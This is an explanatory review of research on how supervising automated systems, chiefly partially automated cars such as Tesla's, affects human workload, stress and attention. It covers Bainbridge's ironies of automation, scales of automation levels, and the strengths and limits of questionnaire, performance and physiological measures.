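# How handing control to automated systems affects human stress, workload and attention

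## What handing over control asks of a person

Delegating control means letting a machine carry out a task, or make some of the decisions involved, while a person keeps some responsibility for the result. Pilots delegate to autopilots, plant operators to process computers, and drivers to systems that steer and brake. More recently, programmers and office workers have delegated to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. The person's job usually shifts from doing the task to supervising the machine. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued for more than forty years about whether this shift makes people calmer, more strained or just bored.

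Driving is probably the most familiar case. Tesla's system, sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in some countries and Tesla Assisted Driving in others, steers the car and controls its speed. It had 1.74 million paying customers by the third quarter of 2026, according to the news report *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system for Dutch roads in April 2026, but its *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* stresses that the car does not drive itself and that the driver remains responsible. Sensors check that the driver is watching the road and has their hands free to take the wheel.

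A driver who switches this system on stops turning the wheel, stops working the pedals, and stops making the constant small corrections that hold a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. In exchange, the driver has to:

- keep watching the road, as before
- watch the car too: whether the system is on, what the display shows, what the car seems about to do
- judge whether the next move is safe, without having chosen it
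- be ready to steer or brake at once, with or without a warning
- answer for the outcome

SAE (2021), the engineering society behind the standard six-level scale of driving automation, calls this level 2, or partial driving automation. In its chart, SAE tells the person in the driver's seat that "you must constantly supervise". At level 3 the person must drive only when the system prompts them to, and at levels 4 and 5 the system never requires them to drive. Supervising involves almost no visible action, so an attentive driver and a daydreaming one can sit in the same position with their eyes pointed the same way.

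In *Acclimatizing to automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019) put nine people in a Tesla on British motorways in 2016, for about 64 minutes each. The drivers overrode the automation 13 times in total, or roughly once per 45 minutes of driving. A typical reason was an exit ramp where the lane markings split and the car had trouble choosing a line. Newer systems behave differently, so the rate is dated, but supervised automation still typically involves long stretches with nothing to correct, followed by an urgent correction.

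### Manual, supervisory and fully automatic control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. The person instructs an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. Heikoop and colleagues, following a scheme by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, place it between two simpler arrangements, manual control and fully automatic control. In manual control, the driver works the wheel and pedals and continuously sees how the car responds. In fully automatic control, the person only sets a destination or hits an emergency stop. In supervisory control, a computer continuously senses and corrects the car's position, while the person gives occasional instructions and monitors both the computer's displays and the road.

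The idea developed in work on machines for places that are dangerous for people. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A system under development at MIT around that time illustrates the supervisor's work. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm through the job once and recorded the steps: grip the nut, give it half a turn, pull. The operator could then press one button and watch the arm repeat the steps until it pulled without resistance, which meant the nut was free. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

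That operator and the Tesla driver were both doing supervisory control, but the operator had written the plan and so knew what the arm would do next and what would count as a mistake. The driver of a partially automated car has to infer the car's plan from its behavior and a display.

### Levels of automation

"Supervisory" can describe anything from a computer that offers advice to one that acts and tells the person afterwards. The level of automation is how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does without the person. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-step scale, which later researchers have reworded many times. The version below follows *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard.

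| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it judges that necessary |
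| 10 | Acts entirely on its own |

At level 5, the machine acts only if someone approves, so an operator who stops paying attention causes a delay. At level 6 and above, it acts by default, so the same lapse lets mistakes through.

Supervised driving belongs at about level 7 on Sheridan's scale, since the car steers without asking for approval and the driver then sees the result. The same system is only level 2 on SAE's scale because the person must keep watching. For tasks with a lot of uncertainty and risk, FAA guidance recommends that automation go no further than suggesting an action, which is level 4 on Sheridan's scale. A car cannot wait for the driver to approve every steering correction, so driving systems rely on the driver to catch errors after they begin.

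Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale of automation levels with four. They divided a task into gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting, and argued that designers can automate each function to a different degree. A collision warning gathers and analyzes information but leaves the decision and the braking to the driver. Ordinary cruise control carries out a decision the driver has already made. Tesla's system performs all four functions, which relieves the driver of most of the deciding and acting. But the driver still has to gather and analyze information alongside the system to know when to step in.

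Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human activity and does not just replace it. Some critics think that any list of automation levels hides this. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations (2019)* relays an objection from the researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods that such lists make it look as though a designer only has to pick a level, on the assumption that a machine can take over a human function without changing anything else. The objection seems right to the extent that knowing a system's level reveals little about the remaining human work. Two systems can both be at level 7 even though one gives its supervisor a clear view of what it is doing and the other gives almost none. The levels are still a useful shorthand for who acts and who has to object.

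### Workload, stress, attention, vigilance and situation awareness

Researchers distinguish between less work, less stress and less attention, which people often treat as the same thing. Much of the disagreement about automation comes from studies that measured different ones.

Mental workload is how much a task demands relative to the mental resources a person has to meet those demands, so the same junction is a heavier workload for a learner driver than for a taxi driver. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, note that performance suffers both when too much is happening (overload) and when too little is (underload).

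A stress state is a person's short-term mix of engagement, distress and worry during a task, along with bodily signs such as a faster heartbeat. It can easily differ from what the person's workload would suggest. Someone stuck at a level crossing and late for a flight has nothing to do but may be very tense, while a good chess player in a difficult position may be working as hard as they can and enjoying it.

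Attention is the directing of limited mental resources at some things and therefore away from others. Vigilance is attention sustained over a long period to catch rare signals. People tend to catch fewer of these signals as a watch goes on, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a driver with situation awareness sees brake lights ahead and realizes that the van alongside is about to swerve because of them.

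*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) shows how these can differ. Twelve pilots flew a simulator with three jobs: following a flight path, watching a panel of lights and gauges, and finding and firing at ground targets. Only the targeting could be automated. In the full version, the computer found and identified the target and fired at it, while in the partial version the pilot did the firing. Pilots still had to monitor the targeting in the full version, because Hancock asked them afterwards how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed.

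Pilots held the flight path best with full automation, but they responded to the lights and gauges more slowly than with partial automation, taking 3.81 seconds on average compared with 3.28. Their own ratings of workload, which covered time pressure, mental effort and stress, did not differ significantly between any of the conditions.

Hancock had expected the pilots to find full automation more taxing because it made them responsible for a weapon they did not control. The ratings did not support this, but they are weak evidence against it. The study had only twelve pilots, each trial lasted four or six minutes, and Hancock suspected that the unequal trial lengths had masked a difference.

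Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, had a similar experience on real roads when she kept a record of six months of driving a Tesla. Heikoop and colleagues report that she found her situation awareness improved with the automation on, because she could spend less effort on controlling the car and more on traffic and signs. Her workload ratings were toward the low end. She also had lapses of attention and was sometimes confused about which mode the car was in. Endsley is only one driver, and an unusually well-informed one, but her experience shows that automation can free a person's attention without determining what the person attends to.

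*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects (2025)* gives the common summary of the wider literature, which is that higher levels of automation lower perceived workload but risk poorer situation awareness and more missed failures. If that's right, a supervisor's report that the work is easy doesn't show that the supervision is working.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why supervision goes wrong. It deals mainly with chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge began with the attitude of designers, who saw the human operator as unreliable and tried to remove as much of the operator's work as they could. The tasks they could not work out how to automate stayed with the operator, as an arbitrary collection that nobody had designed as a job. The operator also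 had two general duties, to monitor the automation and to take over when it failed.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who only monitors for long enough becomes a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades. Operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they have neither the extra skill nor the lighter workload they need.

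A person who takes over from automation also needs to know what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to the controls by an alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information. Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem, meaning that people who have been watching automation instead of doing the task intervene slowly or poorly. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, and that engineers who could not provide one should not build the process if the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

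Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated system was close to impossible for a person. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can alert the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

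She described the resulting job as "very boring but very responsible". At one automated plant she knew of, operators on the night shift switched the process back to manual unless managers were present. She concluded that the most successful systems may require the most spending on training, because they rarely need a human and so give their operators the least practice.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and some parts apply to other settings better than others. The half-hour limit on attention requires the most caution, because a driver, unlike someone staring at a blank screen, has plenty to watch even if the automation rarely fails. The point about losing skills through lack of practice seems to depend much less on the setting.

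Bainbridge also cited evidence that automation can help. In one study, an autopilot improved performance in a busy simulated cockpit, although people did better by hand when they had only one simple thing to control. In a preliminary survey of operators, stress and workload were lower, and health better, where the process was highly controllable, whether by hand or through adequate automation. The survey found only correlations, but it suggests that a lack of control over the process may be what wears people down, and that automation can either cause or correct that lack.

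### Four views of the supervisor's load

Researchers have drawn four conclusions about how supervising automation affects people. In the relief view, handing over a task leaves the person with less to do and spare capacity for something else. In the strain view, supervising is hard and stressful because it demands constant attention to something that rarely needs it. In the underload view, too little demand leaves people tired, bored and slow to react when they have to step in. In the fourth view, stress depends on choice and responsibility, so the same automation can calm one person and strain another, depending on whether they chose to hand over the task, can take it back, and will be blamed if it goes wrong.

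## How stress, workload and attention are measured

The four views predict different readings. Relief should show up as lower workload ratings and quick responses to a second task, strain as reported distress and bodily arousal, and underload as falling engagement and slower responses late in a long session. If the fourth view is right, any of these readings should depend on whether people chose the automation. No instrument records workload, stress or attention directly. Researchers ask people how a task felt, time their responses, or record signals from the heart, skin, eyes and brain, and all of these measures also change for reasons unrelated to automation.

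### Questionnaires

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the most popular measure of workload. NASA's Ames Research Center developed it over three years through more than 40 laboratory, simulator and in-flight experiments. After a task, the person rates it on six scales by marking a position on a line for each, which the researcher converts to a rating from 0 to 100. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the person also picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The table shows a worked example with invented answers.

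| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking and perceiving required | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity required | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Performance | Own success, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 60 | 4 | 240 |
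| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 270 | 15 | 840 |

The raw score is the plain average, 270 / 6 = 45. The weighted score, 840 / 15 = 56, is higher because the person gave the most weight to mental demand and effort, which also had the highest ratings.

Many researchers skip the weights. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, call the weighting step obsolete and describe the raw score as recommended, citing an earlier analysis in which it performed about as well. They also point out that anyone who answers the 15 comparisons consistently will produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the top scale always supplies a third of the total weight and the bottom scale drops out, whatever their real importance. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) instead proposes a more compact way to collect the same weights,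 with less time and frustration for participants. Either choice seems defensible, but the same experience could score 45 in one study and 56 in another if only one of them uses weights.

Interpreting a score also needs care. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers that found an average TLX score of 42. In another review, two groups of people who had only waited still averaged 12.0 and 14.8, so an idle supervisor will not score zero. The scale probably isn't linear, so a score of 80 doesn't represent a third more workload than a score of 60. Some people also mark the performance line the wrong way round, because it runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high.

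Ratings also depend on memory and on what people take to be the source of the difficulty. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, describe a driving simulator study in which people rated their effort as lower when the lanes were wider, even though they also drove considerably faster. They also note that a few peaks can dominate a rating of a whole session. A supervisor's rating of a dull hour may mostly reflect one frightening moment, but the final score does not show whether it does.

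Automation creates extra problems for the TLX. A driver who stops steering will report less physical demand. If that rating falls from 20 to 0 and nothing else changes, the raw score drops by 3.3 points with no change in mental work. The performance question becomes ambiguous, because the driver could be rating the car's driving or their own monitoring of it. The TLX also gives little information about tiredness. NASA's developers dropped a fatigue scale from an earlier version because they found it irrelevant to workload, and they treated stress as redundant with frustration. A low score therefore doesn't rule out boredom or sleepiness in someone supervising an automated system.

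The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire (DSSQ) is better suited to that case. *Profiling Task Stress With The Dundee State Questionnaire* (Matthews, Szalma and colleagues, 2013) describes 11 narrow scales that group into three dimensions: task engagement, distress and worry. According to Gerald Matthews in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, engagement combines energy, motivation and concentration; distress combines tension, unhappiness and low confidence; and worry combines self-consciousness, low self-esteem and intrusive thoughts. People who have too much to do typically become distressed. People on a long watch for rare signals tend to become both distressed and disengaged, and a single stress score would miss the disengagement.

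The full DSSQ has 90 items, which is a lot to fill in before and after every task. The Short Stress State Questionnaire is a 24-item version. People rate each item from 1 to 5 before and after the task, and the researcher analyzes the difference so that each person's usual level of enthusiasm cancels out. For example, someone whose average on the engagement items falls from 4.0 to 2.8 has a change score of −1.2.

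The three dimensions may not hold everywhere. Ringgold, Shields and colleagues (2024), in *The Short Stress State Questionnaire in German (SSSQ-G)*, gave a German translation to 213 people, mostly students, before and after stressful tasks such as a mock job interview. Three factors fitted the answers poorly, so the researchers needed six, including motivation and confidence, with no single engagement factor. This could be due to the translation or to the tasks, since a job interview in front of an expressionless panel is very different from an hour of monitoring. Still, a change in "engagement" may sometimes be a change in only one of its components.

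### Response times, eye movements and questions during the task

Performance on the main task is a poor guide to workload, because people can often keep it steady by trying harder. Researchers therefore add a small second task and treat performance on it as a sign of spare capacity. The standard version in driving research is the detection response task. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024) used it on real highways for *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*. A small motor on the driver's left arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a switch on a finger as quickly as possible. They then computed the average response time and the hit rate, the share of vibrations the driver responded to. Slower responses and more misses normally indicate a higher cognitive load.

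The logic holds only if drivers have a single pool of attention and divide it the same way throughout. A buzz on the arm competes less with watching the road than a light on the windshield would, so the task can miss purely visual load. Drivers may also change how seriously they take the buzzes. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock give the example of a researcher who finds slower button presses on curves and can't tell whether the curve demanded more thought or the steering got in the way of the finger. Automation removes the steering, and that alone could speed up responses. A slow response could also come from a wandering mind rather than a high workload, and researchers disagree about which explanation fits partial automation. The buzzes may also help a bored driver stay awake, which would hide some of the underload the task is meant to detect.

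Eye trackers use cameras to follow where a person looks. Researchers then compute the share of time the eyes are on the road, the length of each glance away from it, the duration of each fixation (a pause of the eyes on one spot) and how widely the fixations spread. Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2018) report in *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system* that people monitoring an unmanned ground vehicle in a simulation made shorter fixations under higher load. But the harder version had two windows to watch instead of one. A display's layout can change glance patterns as much as its difficulty does, so the second window may have shortened fixations by giving people more reason to move their eyes.

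Driver-monitoring systems rely on gaze, which can show inattention much more reliably than attention because a daydreaming driver's eyes can point the same way as an attentive driver's.

Researchers can use a freeze test to measure what someone has taken in. They stop the simulator at an unannounced moment, blank the screens and question the person. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley developed. For a driver, the questions might cover what was in the next lane (perceiving), whether it was closing in (understanding) and whether the car was about to change lanes (anticipating). The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. A stable score requires several freezes per session, and people soon learn what to memorize. The test also relies on recall, so a driver who noticed a van but forgot it when the screens went blank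 will be scored as unaware of it.

Researchers cannot pause traffic on a real highway to question a driver, but they can ask questions while the task continues. *Comparison Of Measures Used To Assess The Workload* (2015) reports an experiment in which spoken prompts tested whether people monitoring a robot knew its direction of travel and surroundings. With this method the task does not have to stop, but the questions add to it and can prompt the person to look for the answer.

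### Heart, skin, pupils and hormones

Bodily measures have the advantage of running continuously without requiring anyone to answer questions. Most of them reflect the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts the heart, sweat glands and pupils without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, while its parasympathetic branch slows the heart, mainly through the vagus nerve. The basic weakness of these measures is that stress, mental effort and climbing stairs all affect the same organs.

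Heart rate, the number of beats per minute, is the simplest of these measures. It tends to rise with mental demand, but also with physical effort, because working muscles need more blood. A driver who stops turning the wheel and working the pedals uses their muscles less, so their heart can slow even if their mind is as busy as before. A lower heart rate under automation is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that mental demand has fallen.

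In *Stress Evaluation in Simulated Autonomous and Manual Driving*, Zontone, Affanni and colleagues (2020) tested 13 volunteers in a professional driving simulator. Average heart rate was generally higher when people drove by hand, but the researchers thought physical activity could explain part of the difference and left heart rate out of their automatic stress detector. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* notes that squatting can raise heart rate in a way that looks like mental load, and that physical demand can also mask a real change in mental load.

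Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between successive beats. Even a resting heart doesn't tick like a clock, and mental demand usually makes it more regular. The most common measure in automation research is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For N intervals between beats, the formula is:

RMSSD = √(sum of squared differences between neighboring intervals / (N − 1))

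If four consecutive intervals between heartbeats are 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds, the successive differences are 20, −30 and 20. Their squares are 400, 900 and 400, which average 566.7, and the square root of that average is the RMSSD, 23.8 milliseconds. These intervals correspond to a heart rate of about 75 beats per minute, but another heart could beat at that rate with a much higher or lower RMSSD.

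Four beats are only enough for an illustration. *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* gives five minutes as the conventional minimum recording length, although some researchers have proposed windows as short as 10 seconds. A five-minute window is fine for comparing two long drives but far too long to isolate the response to a two-second emergency. One missed or extra beat creates a large false difference between intervals, and squaring makes it larger, so Lohani and colleagues inspected and corrected every recording by eye. Wearable devices now also collect heart data in ordinary workplaces, including from software developers, but nobody there controls for the effects of coffee or short walks.

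Another family of measures splits heart rate variability by frequency. Billman (2013), in *The LF/HF ratio does not accurately measure cardiac sympatho-vagal balance*, gives the usual bands as 0.04 to 0.15 hertz for low frequency (LF) and 0.15 to 0.4 hertz for high frequency (HF). The HF band covers rhythms that repeat about every 2.5 to 7 seconds, including normal breathing. Researchers traditionally assumed that LF power reflected the sympathetic branch and HF power the parasympathetic branch, so they took a high LF/HF ratio as a sign of stress.

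The assumption about LF power has not held up. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* cites work in which blocking either branch with the other intact cut LF power by about 75 percent, so LF power depends on both. The two branches also don't always move in opposite directions, since both can become more active at once. Even if they did, the ratio would be hard to interpret. If LF and HF power both start at 600 units, the ratio rises from 1 to 2 whether LF power doubles to 1,200 or HF power halves to 300. *Everything Hertz* also questions whether comparing the two bands has any mathematical basis. Studies of stress still use the ratio, but a claim about automation that rests mainly on it deserves little weight.

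Sweat is a purer signal of sympathetic nervous activity. Researchers pass a weak current between two electrodes on the fingers or palm and measure how well the skin conducts it. They track both the general level, which drifts over minutes, and the brief peaks that follow a surprise. *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations* cites a driving study of 121 people in which skin conductance, heart rate variability and breathing all changed significantly with task difficulty. Heat, humidity and gripping a steering wheel also affect skin conductance.

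Zontone and colleagues used a closely related signal, the voltage between the palm and the back of each hand. Turning the wheel usually disturbs one hand at a time, so their software gave more weight to whichever hand had the calmer signal. It then classified overlapping 15-second stretches of driving as stressed or not. Under automation, fewer stretches counted as stressed, but the peaks during unexpected events were higher. This could happen if automated driving is calm except when something unexpected occurs. Leftover steering noise could also have increased the number of stretches counted as stressed in manual driving, because people in the automated condition rested their hands on their knees. The stress detector was right only 73 percent of the time in an earlier test and raised many false alarms. Steering noise would not obviously explain the higher peaks under automation.

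Pupils widen slightly with mental effort, and eye trackers can record the change many times a second. But pupils respond far more to light, so their size is useful in a simulator with steady lighting and much harder to interpret in a car that drives under bridges. Some software is designed to isolate the quick, small dilations that accompany thinking, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

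Cortisol, a stress hormone, typically peaks in saliva some 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event begins, so a sample can't show which moment in a drive caused the rise. It also follows a daily rhythm. In their studies with the mock job interview, Ringgold and colleagues tested people only between 1 and 9 p.m., and across all five studies they asked participants not to eat, drink or smoke for two hours beforehand. For participants who menstruate, they scheduled sessions in the second half of the cycle, and they excluded people on drugs such as beta-blockers. Even with such controls, cortisol seems to respond best to social threat. An earlier study of a demanding virtual-reality task that Ringgold and colleagues also used found a clear rise in heart rate but ambiguous cortisol results. A flat cortisol reading after an hour of supervising an automated system therefore doesn't prove that the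 hour was easy.

### Brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) records tiny voltages from electrodes on the scalp. A mathematical method called a Fourier transform splits the signal into frequencies, and the signal's strength within a range of frequencies, or band, is called power. Theta power (about 4 to 8 hertz) over the front of the head tends to rise when people concentrate or hold things in memory. Alpha power (8 to 12 hertz), which is strongest toward the back of the head, tends to fall as demand increases and rise when people relax.

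Some researchers combine the two by dividing frontal theta by parietal alpha, the alpha recorded over the upper back of the head. If theta rises from 4 to 5 units while alpha falls from 8 to 5, the ratio doubles from 0.5 to 1. This ratio is also called the Task Load Index, but it is unrelated to NASA's questionnaire of the same name. In an experiment by Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), reported in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, it distinguished people doing one monitoring task from people doing two. The ratio alone doesn't show whether theta or alpha has changed, and the two don't always change together. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of experiments with simulated cockpit tasks, lists one in which frontal theta responded to load while parietal alpha stayed the same.

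The ambiguity of alpha is a bigger concern for research on supervision. Alpha can be high because a driver finds the task easy or because the driver has stopped paying attention to it, so the relief view and the underload view predict the same reading. Blinks, eye movements and tense muscles also add noise, and a driver who is steering produces more noise than one who is sitting still.

Frontal asymmetry compares alpha power on the two sides of the forehead, usually by subtracting the logarithm of the left side's power from that of the right. Less alpha suggests more activity, so a positive value suggests a more active left side. Many researchers associate a positive value with wanting to approach something and a negative value with withdrawal. The measure is meant to capture motivation and emotion more than workload. *Frontal Alpha Asymmetry and Electrodermal Activity* examines it together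 with skin signals under cognitive load and sleep deprivation. People differ in their asymmetry at rest, so a single reading during a drive means very little without a baseline taken beforehand.

Two other techniques track the brain's blood supply. Near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the forehead and uses the amount that returns at each wavelength to estimate how much oxygen the blood in the front of the brain is carrying. More effort usually brings more oxygenated blood several seconds later. Transcranial Doppler sonography uses ultrasound at the temples to measure how fast blood flows through the brain's main arteries. Matthews reports that this speed declines as people lose engagement with a task, which makes it one of the few bodily measures directly linked to underload. Spectroscopy also picks up blood in the scalp, and the ultrasound probe has to stay at the right angle.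 Both techniques are more practical in a control room than in a moving car.

### Reliable measures that diverge

Individual measures of stress, workload and attention can be quite consistent and still be only weakly related to one another. Many of the instruments are flawed, but the evidence suggests that noise is not the main reason their results differ and that better sensors would not make them agree.

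Lohani and colleagues studied 71 drivers on real highways. Each driver made four visits, driving a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo on separate visits. They drove each car with partial automation in one direction and by hand in the other, for at least 18 minutes each way. The researchers recorded five measures at once and calculated an intraclass correlation for each, which is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from changes between drives. A value of 1 means that each person's readings are identical on every drive, and 0 means that one person's readings are no more alike than readings from different people.

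| Measure | Reliability with partial automation | Reliability driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| EEG alpha power | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Heart rate | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Heart rate variability (RMSSD) | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Detection response time | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection hit rate | 0.62 | 0.63 |

These figures are respectable for a public road, with different cars and changing traffic. They show that the measures are stable, but not that they are sensitive to workload. A person's height, for example, would score close to 1 without indicating workload at all. The 0.96 for alpha power means that almost all of the variation was between drivers, and much of that could come from differences in how strong a signal each driver's brain produces.

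The correlations between measures were much weaker. With partial automation on, a driver's heart rate on the four occasions correlated at only 0.09 with alpha power and −0.01 with response time. Strong correlations appeared mainly between measures from the same equipment, such as heart rate and heart rate variability (−0.66). The researchers also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far one general factor could account for all five measures. The estimate was 0.36, rising to 0.67 when they allowed for several factors.

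In the automated drives, alpha and response time correlated positively, at 0.19 within drivers and 0.26 between them. This was one of the few significant links between measures from different equipment. Higher alpha, which is associated with relaxation, went with slower responses, whereas the correlation should be negative if higher load lowers alpha and slows responses. The correlations are small, and manual driving produced similar ones. But they are consistent with some slow responses coming from low engagement, and they make it hard to treat alpha and response time as measures of the same thing.

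In a 2015 laboratory experiment, Matthews and colleagues had 150 people monitor a simulated unmanned ground vehicle while recording their brain waves, heartbeats, blood flow, blood oxygen and eye movements. Each measure was reliable, and several responded to the difficulty of the task, but no general workload factor emerged. In Matthews's correlations from the project, the measures formed five groups, one for each type of sensor, and the strongest correlation between different sensors was −0.29. NASA-TLX scores correlated with the body and brain measures at between −0.08 and 0.19, so none of these measures accounted for more than about 4 percent of the variation in how loaded people felt. TLX scores correlated far more strongly with distress on the DSSQ, at 0.61, so when people rate their workload, they seem to be reporting something close to how upset the task makes them.

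The pattern also appeared in surgery. *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting* compared skin signals with a surgical version of the TLX and found correlations from −0.06 to 0.35, none significant.

In their 2019 article, Matthews and colleagues take seriously the possibility that workload measures diverge because workload isn't a real thing. They accept that faulty measurement explains some of the divergence, but doubt that perfect instruments would remove it, because a feeling of being busy, a faster heartbeat and a slower button press come from different processes and have no obvious reason to change together. They also describe simulations in which higher demand reduced heart rate variability in some tasks and increased it in others. They propose either using each measure for whatever it can predict, regardless of what it represents, or treating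 ratings as a measure of how people think they are coping.

The measures are also limited in how well they predict performance. Across ten sets of results with between 101 and 342 people each, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock found that higher overall TLX scores went with worse performance in only four. In a simulated drive designed to be tiring, TLX scores had practically no correlation with steering or reaction to hazards. But Matthews found that DSSQ engagement correlated at 0.45 with accuracy at spotting changes on a map, and that bodily measures added some predictive power of their own, so the measures carry useful but different information.

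These studies may well overstate the divergence. Most of the correlations compare different people, who differ for reasons that have nothing to do with workload. In Matthews's data, theta and alpha power correlated at more than 0.6 even though load should push them in opposite directions, presumably because some people have stronger brain signals. Lohani and colleagues did compare measurements within each driver, but all of their drives were ordinary highway cruising, and measures can't rise and fall together if the demand barely changes. In 2015, when Matthews and colleagues analyzed the change from low to high workload, heart rate variability and frontal blood oxygen did vary together, forming a sort of effort factor. Studies that track the same person through large swings in demand may well find more agreement.

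One measure can't safely be substituted for another. In a single experiment, automation could well lower TLX scores, leave alpha power unchanged and slow responses, and supporters of three different views could each cite the results.

### What a sound study needs

A study of automation needs a manual baseline, in which the same people do the same task by hand. Without one, stress measured with the automation on might come from the road. Lohani and colleagues used the same highways in both directions and varied the order of the manual and automated drives, so that practice and tiredness would not always favor one condition. A manual baseline doesn't control for physical effort, because automation removes some of it. To account for that, researchers need at least one measure that doesn't depend on how much the driver moves, or a way to match movement in both conditions.

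Bodily measures also need a resting baseline. Suppose one driver's heart rate goes from 60 beats per minute at rest to 72 while supervising, and another's goes from 78 to 80. The second driver has the higher reading, but the first driver's heart rate rose six times as much. Questionnaires have a similar problem, because people can give quite different ratings even when they are all just waiting. Researchers usually ignore this, but having people rate a very easy task beforehand would help.

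It makes sense to use several kinds of measure, chosen to suit the view being tested. A test of the underload view, for example, needs an engagement scale and some check on responsiveness, because people may give low TLX scores whether they are comfortable or bored. But *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the field, finds that researchers have mostly used only one or two kinds out of ratings, performance and bodily signals. Using more measures raises the chance of a fluke result, so researchers should decide in advance which measures will count as evidence for which claim.

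People also differ in which signals respond to workload. Some may show it clearly in heart measures but hardly at all in brain waves, while others show the opposite pattern. Teo and colleagues handled this by first giving each participant an easy and a hard task, then building an individual index from the measures that changed for that person. This is a lot of work, but averaging everyone's heart rate together can hide a real effect. Small samples make real effects even harder to detect. A study needs roughly 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, which is about the largest between the TLX and any sensor in Matthews's data.

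Finally, the session has to be long enough for the effect to appear. Hancock's brief simulator trials could show a change in workload but could hardly show the fatigue of a long watch. Lohani and colleagues analyzed 18 minutes per condition and acknowledged that they had not examined when vigilance or fatigue might start to alter the readings. Supervisors often work for hours. A study of underload should run at least until boredom sets in and report results in successive blocks of time, because an average over the whole session can hide a decline in the last twenty minutes.

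## The view that handing over tasks lightens the load

A driver who steers by hand has to look at the road and correct the car's course at least once every three seconds. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, take this figure from earlier research and use it in a simple model of the driver's task. The core of the relief view is the capacity a driver gains when a machine takes over both steering and speed. The corrections stop, and the driver can spend the time looking further ahead, reading signs or planning a route.

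Handing over the steering could lighten a driver's load even if supervision still takes effort. A manual driver has to watch the road and steer, so it seems natural that watching alone would be less demanding. But a supervisor also has to watch the machine, so this view holds only if that takes less effort than steering did.

How much handing over the steering lightens the load also depends on which of the driver's resources it was using. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, describe a theory in which people have partly separate resources for seeing, hearing, speaking and moving their hands, plus a shared pool for thinking. Handing over the steering frees the hands and, to some extent, the eyes. It may free very little of the thinking pool, because experienced drivers keep a car in its lane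 almost without thought. One version of the theory predicts that supervised automation won't reduce a skilled driver's workload at all.

Some arguments for automation concern stress as well as workload. In *From fly by wire to drive by wire*, Stanton and Marsden list three arguments for automation, one of which is that driving is extremely stressful, so automating parts of it could make drivers' lives noticeably better.

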